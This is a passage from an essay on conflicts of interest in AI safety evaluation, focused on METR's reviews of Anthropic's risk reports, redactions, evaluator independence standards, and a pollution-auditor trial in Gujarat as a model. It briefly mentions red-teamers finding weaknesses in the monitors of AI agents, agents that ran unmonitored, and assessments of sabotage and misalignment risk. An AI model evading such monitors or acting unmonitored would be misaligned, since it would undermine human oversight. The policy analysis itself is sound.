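| A high guess, without the estimator knowing | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, with the estimator knowing | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they guessed $6.02 below the suggestion instead of $3.35, an extra discount of $2.67. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimators were further off than they would have been without disclosure. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers who expect a discount may exaggerate to make up for it, and that those who have warned their listeners may feel freer to mislead them.

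Unlike students guessing at coins for a few dollars, engineers have professional reputations to protect, and a developer's safety claims may be checked later. Disclosure can also help when advisers can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that people were more likely to turn down a conflict if they would have to disclose it. A safety specialist could similarly refuse shares in her employer if the company offered to pay her in cash. But a statement in a safety report that its writers work for the developer is unlikely to protect readers much, because they already know that and still have to guess how much to discount its claims.

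### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he estimated his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take their shares.

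The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They said employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mainly covered illegal conduct and many of the dangers came from conduct that was legal. Six signatories stayed anonymous, and only one of the seven who gave their names still worked at either company.

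The signatories asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and for a culture in which staff can criticise openly.

California's SB 53 has since met some of these demands. It forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a serious danger, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger isn't covered. They must also report to the authorities or to suitable people within the company, so a safety tester who tells a newspaper isn't protected. A tester worried about a chatbot's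 effect on lonely teenagers may not be covered either, since the act deals with catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

Employees can now pass on the most serious warnings at less risk to themselves. These changes don't help when an expert has talked herself out of being worried, because she thinks she has nothing to report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

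Anthropic regularly publishes reports in which its staff argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them, usually with access to material that the public hadn't seen. METR depends on Anthropic for that access, so its independence is open to question, but its reviews are the best available check on what a developer's experts write about their employer's products.

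The earliest review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was fairly favourable. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and thought Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance in what it kept secret. Anthropic revised the report in response to criticism, and the number of significant problems METR listed fell from six in an earlier version of its review to three in the final one. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, which was sensible because it was relying on the company's own account.

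METR was much harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff on how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

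In October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the next report, from August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

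In each of these reviews METR accepted the staff's conclusion, but in 2026 it found the case weaker than the staff did. The Cochrane reviewers saw something similar in sponsored drug studies, whose conclusions often went further than their results. However, any careful reader would find faults in work like this, and METR has published no comparable reviews of risk reports written by people with nothing to gain. It is therefore hard to say how many of the faults come from working for the developer and how many from the difficulty of the subject.

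### The two versions of the August report

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors could make dangerous advances faster than anyone can test them, so Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for this speedup. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

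The public version put the speed-up just on the safe side of that number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with that of the private version, which METR read.

| Public version | Private version |
|---|---|
| AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate was just below 2 |
| | The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low |
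| | It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

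The public sentence is not false, since "not yet" is the likelier answer if the best estimate is a little under two and probably errs on the high side. But a reader would take it to mean that Anthropic was confident of being below the line, when its staff had written that they might be above it. Commercial secrecy could justify withholding the measurements behind the estimate, but it is much harder to see how publishing the words "but it may be" would have helped a rival.

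Nobody outside Anthropic knows who chose the wording, or why. An editor may have thought the qualification fussy, or a lawyer may have wanted a definite sentence. Either way, the staff's doubt was written down but didn't reach the public, so the problem seems to be more with how their judgement was reported than with the judgement itself.

The rest of the report is evidence against deliberate concealment. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and admitted that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for volunteering embarrassing facts, such as that agents with access to sensitive resources once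 ran without monitoring. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have asked for an external review of the report but hadn't.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's response to METR has mainly concerned a later, larger METR study of how fast Anthropic does research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from that study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said they protected commercial secrets and avoided teaching rivals to speed up their own research. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and helps approve its releases. As a co-founder, he presumably owns a large stake in the company.

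Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. White replied for the company on 4 December that it broadly agreed with METR but could not hand over the missing material (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He pointed out that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He also said the company's reasoning added to his concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

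White doesn't explain in the letter why the public version of the August report left out the possibility that the speed-up had already reached two. Anthropic did become more open about the threshold itself. In early November it told investors, in the filing for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, already thought on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it.

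### How far to discount a conflicted expert

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, so a new one has a 10% chance of being unsafe before anyone examines it. An unbiased expert judges 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones to be safe. Out of 1,000 systems, she therefore clears 810 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones. If she clears a system, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 20 in 830, or about 2.4%.

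Out of 900 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, a biased expert approves about 97% of the safe ones (873) and 70% of the unsafe ones (70). When she says a system is safe, the chance that it is unsafe is therefore 70 in 943, or about 7.4%, down from 10%. About five such assurances would provide as much evidence of safety as one from the unbiased expert, but only if the five experts made their mistakes independently, which colleagues rarely do.

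The biased expert warns less often, however, and her warnings are slightly more reliable as a result. The unbiased expert warns about 80 unsafe systems and 90 safe ones, so a system she calls unsafe has an 80 in 170 chance of being unsafe, or about 47%. The biased expert warns about only 30 unsafe systems and 27 safe ones, so the chance is 30 in 57, or about 53%. A reader who discounted everything she said because she works for the developer would lose her most useful evidence.

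These percentages are invented, but Pham-Kanter's results give a rough idea of how realistic they are. If the unbiased expert's odds of saying "safe" rose by a factor of 1.49 for every system, as for an FDA adviser with ties only to the company, a system she called safe would have a 3.1% chance of being dangerous. If her odds rose by a factor of 4.97, as for members of the company's advisory boards, that chance would be 5.9%, and a system she called unsafe would have about a 69% chance of being dangerous. So the example somewhat overstates how unreliable conflicted experts are, unless an employee's bias is larger than an adviser's.

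A warning deserves this extra weight only if it goes against the expert's interests. Some people joined AI companies because they feared the technology, and a company may profit from hinting that its model is dangerously powerful. An expert biased toward warning might call about 85% of unsafe systems unsafe, but also 20% of safe ones, and her warning would then raise the chance that a system is unsafe to only about 32%. The extra weight also depends on how the pressure works. If managers suppressed two-thirds of all warnings at random, the rest would be exactly as strong evidence as an unbiased expert's warnings.

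### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Discounting an expert's advice is harder when experts contradict each other. A developer's tester might tell an assembly that a model is safe to release, while an outside specialist tells it to wait. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and identified five kinds of evidence the layperson could use.

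The members can start by comparing the experts' arguments. They may not understand the technical claims, but they can notice if one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman is cautious about this, since a quick and fluent speaker may just be good at debating, and a developer can afford to send a good debater.

They can also count how many other experts agree with each side, but Goldman warns that the count alone is weak evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds nothing to his word. A second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If twenty employees have all read the same internal test report, their agreement therefore adds little to the word of the person who wrote it.

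Goldman's next kind of evidence is credentials and the opinions of people who can judge expertise. The assembly would learn little from these, because there is no licence for judging AI releases. It should also ask about the experts' interests and biases. The tester has an obvious conflict of interest, but the outside specialist may have one too, perhaps because she consults for a rival or has built her career on predicting disaster.

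That leaves the two experts' track records, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best guide. Someone who can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still check the prediction by looking at the sky on the day. AI testers could make similarly checkable predictions before a launch, such as how many times attackers will get past a model's safeguards in the first month. If anyone makes these forecasts now, most stay inside the company. A regulator could require developers' staff to file them before launch and publish the results later, which would also show which experts had been biased and by how much.

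### What employees contribute

These problems are not enough reason to replace employed experts with outsiders. A tester inside the company can watch a model during training, examine versions that are never released, and ask the engineers why a model did something strange. METR's findings about Anthropic depended on internal measurements and interviews with the company's staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included.

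Outsiders weren't more alert to the speed-up either. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at another non-profit, had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. In September, Anthropic had publicly put it at 1.5 times or more. METR later settled on about two times, so even Anthropic's public estimate was closer than the outsiders' had been, despite the company's conflict of interest.

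Many employees at AI developers took their jobs because they were worried about the technology's risks. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and both companies employ people whose work is to find reasons not to trust a model. Anthropic had its Alignment Stress-Testing Team write a critical review of the 2025 sabotage report, and gave METR an unredacted draft of the report.

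Employees have also helped stop releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, at a real cost to the company. Anthropic has paused the release of its next frontier model, according to a question from the MP David Reed in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), though the record doesn't show whether its safety staff pushed for the pause. Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic used internally in the summer, is a weaker example, because the company told Axios it was exploratory and never meant for release.

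These cases show that an employed expert's objection can prevail when executives are willing to listen. Outsiders can learn much less from them about an expert's approval, because nobody can count the launches that should have been stopped but weren't. A regulator could make better use of both objections and approvals if it received the testers' assessment directly, in their own words and with their doubts included, before the company wrote its summary. It would then have known in August that Anthropic's staff thought they might already have passed the threshold.

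## Whether outside evaluators remove the conflict of interest

An outside evaluator owns no shares in the developer and doesn't report to its managers, so the evaluator's staff avoid many of the pressures on the developer's own experts. But a developer can usually choose its evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees, remove parts of the report, and decline to invite the same people back. It can also offer them jobs. Some donors who pay for evaluations also have money in AI companies.

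The choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and competent organisations' estimates of that chance average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of five such estimates would typically be about 2.7%. A developer that knew which organisation was the most lenient could pick it and publish a sincere estimate that understated the risk by almost half.

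### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much a developer can control without changing an evaluator's conclusions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed company staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR called its access to internal data unprecedented.

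METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models), and METR used most of them to analyse data.

Brinsa notes that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Midway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion about this, so Anthropic wasn't hiding a finding. Still, outsiders lost a chance to learn whether the company's use of computing power matches its reputation for caution, and they know this only because METR disclosed it.

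Anthropic could redact most of METR's key evidence because it had the right to remove any non-public information from the published study. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

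The redactions matter because the remaining evidence fits a wide range of answers. In its main analysis, METR found benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR settled on about two partly because of material that readers can't see, and its team wasn't unanimous. Readers can learn a good deal from the study if they trust METR's judgement, but they have no way to check that judgement.

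These terms were better than those METR had accepted for a smaller job two months earlier. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before that model's release, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR then approved the final wording. Readers of an edited summary can't tell which sentences the company changed, whereas an evaluator can point out where text has been redacted.

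METR also disclosed that one member of its team for the November study had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, and the refusal is reassuring, but someone considering a job offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company until they decide.

METR was clearly willing to displease Anthropic. Just before the company's planned stock market listing, METR criticised the August risk report and complained that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than they should. But it also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

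### How the need for access shapes a report

METR acknowledged this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May 2026. The report explains that the companies had no right to approve it, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. However, a company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would then not reveal that the company had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

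METR admitted that its need for strong working relationships with companies had influenced both these terms and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator is right to leave out claims it can't defend. Its reluctance to compare companies is a bigger problem, because a regulator would want to know which one was the most careless, and a company that looked worse than its rivals would have a strong reason to improve.

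Silent withdrawal can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 assessments would be unfavourable, and that companies withdraw from half of those. The public then sees 85 reports, 15 of them unfavourable, and would conclude that about 18% of assessments are unfavourable, when the true figure is 30%.

AI developers have more power over METR through access to their models than through money. METR relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could presumably buy many of the tokens it now gets free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to provide it.

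METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download. METR can also test a closed model after its release, as any customer can, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

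Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is useless as a check on Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators, who work inside a company alongside its staff, to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't send its supervisor home, whereas Anthropic can stop working with METR whenever it likes. He also notes that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and he quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. He thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

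Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and that is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but its work can still be useful. In the spring of 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI, again found weaknesses, and published the results. An evaluator whose access can be revoked may still find problems that the staff missed, but the public can't count on it having access when the company has the most to hide.

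### Donors who own part of the industry

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits he can't prove it.

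Even without any such understanding, an evaluator could worry that a harsh report would make its donors poorer. But this pressure is weaker than that on an employee who owns shares, because a donor may not care, may have given out of worry about AI, or may never read the report. An evaluator with many donors can also risk annoying one of them. Donors' influence on which questions an evaluator studies is harder to rule out, because a donor can choose which evaluators to fund by their research interests and never mention a company.

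The United Nations has faced a similar complaint about its scientific panel on AI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the British news site Byline Times had found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies the panel had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN then acknowledged conflicts of interest. These arose even though governments, not developers, appoint the panel's members through the General Assembly. Acknowledging the ties helps readers, but a member with a serious tie should also stay out of decisions about the company concerned.

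### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, who were familiar with the discussions, spoke anonymously because the talks were private.

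The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who spends months inside a frontier developer could learn how it trains its models, and might later work with a rival. But the same information is often necessary for judging the risk, as another of Reuters' sources pointed out. An estimate of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving would help a competitor, but also help the public judge how soon a more dangerous model might arrive.

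According to Reuters, the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The first measure could make staff more careful about what they tell the evaluators, and the second could make the evaluators more biased. FDA advisers with ties to only one company favored it noticeably more than advisers who also had ties to its competitors. An evaluator who can work with only one developer at a time likewise has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement.

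Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting company. It requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and be independent, which includes owning no Anthropic shares and not depending on the company financially or operationally.

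Such a rule is hard to apply to a company like Accenture, which has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help large companies adopt Claude. The partnership probably brings in only a small part of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion a year, so Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its income. But the consultants who sell Claude would not want their own colleagues to report that it was dangerous.

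OpenAI also picked its evaluators when it let four groups start embedded assessments in November. One was Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, still holds that stake, it partly owns a company that is assessing OpenAI. Goodfire might then have a reason to be harsh towards OpenAI, though it also has a reason to keep OpenAI as a partner. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

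### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Section 2.2 rules out any "organizational or financial control" of the evaluator by the company whose system it assesses. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shareholdings. The standard's checklist also covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

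In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers the AEF-1 standard full of loopholes. He had already criticised the forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors and staff who move between the two. He examined AEF-1 because people involved in the project pointed him to it in response.

His best objection concerns the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is waiting to hear about a job there, could still truthfully answer no. METR's team for the November study gave that answer although one member had been in talks with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also found that METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently worked for that company, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this. Scientific journals commonly ask about past interests too. *PNAS* counts those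 held within the 48 months before submission.

METR disclosed the job talks in a separate passage, which AEF-1 doesn't require. But a minimum standard is meant to cover evaluators who wouldn't volunteer this information. The forum could close much of this gap by adding a question about the past four years and another about job offers.

Bak-Coleman also objects that Section 2.2 covers only the company under assessment. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI could therefore assess Anthropic, as long as it disclosed any stake OpenAI held in it. Disclosure would do little to fix this loophole, because readers couldn't tell how far to discount a harsh report on a rival. He suggests learning from two American heart associations that publish medical guidelines jointly. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

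He also argues that AEF-1 is weak on conflicts involving friends and relatives, lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the developer will invite it back. The last criticism is accurate but not much of a complaint about AEF-1, because evaluators can't fix the problem by filling in a better form, and only someone with power over the developer can guarantee another invitation.

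He is less convincing when he complains about the document's length and its many references to work by the forum's own members. A long standard can still be good, and few other people have written about the subject.

### Remedies compared

Each remedy deals with some of the ways in which a developer can influence its evaluator and leaves others open.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the developer can still do |
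|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods between jobs | Evaluators softening a report because they hope to join the developer | Refuse to invite a strict evaluator back |
| Disclosure | Readers overlooking a tie | Almost anything, as long as the evaluator reports the tie |
| Publication rights | The developer removing or rewriting findings | Choose a lenient evaluator, or withhold documents |
| Pooled funding | The developer cutting off a strict evaluator's pay | Choose the evaluator and control its access |
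| Assignment by a third party | The developer choosing a lenient evaluator or dropping a strict one | Withhold documents and redact the report |
| Access rights in law | The developer withholding documents | Choose and pay the evaluator, unless the law forbids it |

Financial auditing already uses waiting periods. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, bars an accounting firm from auditing a publicly traded company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit at that firm during the previous year. A similar rule would suit AI, but a long ban on developers' former employees would exclude many of the few people with the necessary skills. An evaluator could follow the heart associations and let a recent OpenAI employee explain OpenAI's systems to the team but not help write its conclusions.

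Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave worse advice than those who did not have to. Publication rights are a much stronger safeguard, and they need not expose trade secrets. An evaluator could publish its conclusions in its own words while a regulator received the full evidence in confidence. The company would then have to convince the regulator, not just its own lawyers, that a redaction was necessary.

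Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* takes Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, as a model. They began in the 1860s, when factory boilers sometimes exploded and owners in Mannheim pooled their money to pay for an association to inspect them. The article recommends setting up similar trusted institutions for AI before a disaster makes them unavoidable. However, the boiler owners wanted strict inspectors because an explosion would wreck their own factories, and an AI developer that expects other people to bear most of the harm has less reason to want one.

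### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, much as an AI developer might with an evaluator.

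The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The economists left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one that differed in several respects:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set in advance.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements.
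- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this modest reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report.

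The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Copying only the cheapest change would be risky. For instance, paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if the plant could still choose an auditor known to be lenient.

### What would transfer to AI

Paying evaluators from a central fund would be easy. If each developer were assessed by a team of twenty, at $500,000 per person each year, the annual cost would be $10 million per developer, or $50 million for all five frontier developers. That is little for companies that hope to be worth a trillion dollars or more. A regulator could collect the money as a levy, so that no company could reduce its share by complaining about its evaluator.

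Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. Even with three qualified evaluators, a lottery would prevent a developer from always choosing the most lenient. An evaluator who wrote a harsh report would also have the same chance as the others of returning the next year, which would remove the worry about access that METR described. Biological risks and computer security would need separate lotteries.

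Repeat measurements would work for some tests but not others. A second team can run the same thousand attacks on a model's safeguards and see whether it gets about the same failure rate. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. A second opinion on that question is still useful, but if it differs from the first, nobody can measure which evaluator was wrong, so a regulator couldn't fairly reward accuracy.

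AI evaluators are also less likely to invent results than Gujarat's auditors were. Many of those auditors competed for work on price, and some charged less than a proper audit would have cost. METR earns nothing from Anthropic and has its own reputation to protect. The bias to worry about in AI is milder. Evaluators could accept weaker evidence as reassuring, for example, or someone could drop a criticism to avoid a dispute. Reform might therefore improve AI evaluations less than it improved the pollution reports.

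Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water. An accurate AI evaluation would have less effect where officials can't stop a release, though it could still embarrass a company or help people the company had harmed in court.

### Who picks and pays the auditor under the new rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does little to separate auditors from developers. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that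 hires its auditor picks it and usually pays it. The companies will also choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are settled, since those aren't due until 31 January 2027.

The accord makes it harder for a company to drop its auditor quietly, because the company has promised the president that it will have one. But a voluntary pledge gives the auditor no right to see documents, and the company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one and still keep its promise.

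Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. A developer covered by the law can't respond to a harsh audit by giving up audits altogether, which is the main leverage a company has over METR.

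Compulsory audits can still be dishonest, though. In Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory, auditors missed or hid most of the violations while the plants chose and paid them. If developers in Illinois hire their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, auditors who want to be rehired will have much the same reason to be lenient. Banning auditors from owning shares in the developer wouldn't change that. Illinois has until 2028 to have a state office pick auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. It could also have the auditors report directly to the state.

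The European Union comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, so the developer doesn't choose them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules on the access the Commission could demand, including access to a model's weights, to the computers that run it, and at any level the developer gives its own employees. An evaluator with those rights wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the company to keep its access. But the Commission can order such an evaluation only to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the developer's documents aren't enough. Most releases will therefore still depend on evaluators the developer chooses to let in.
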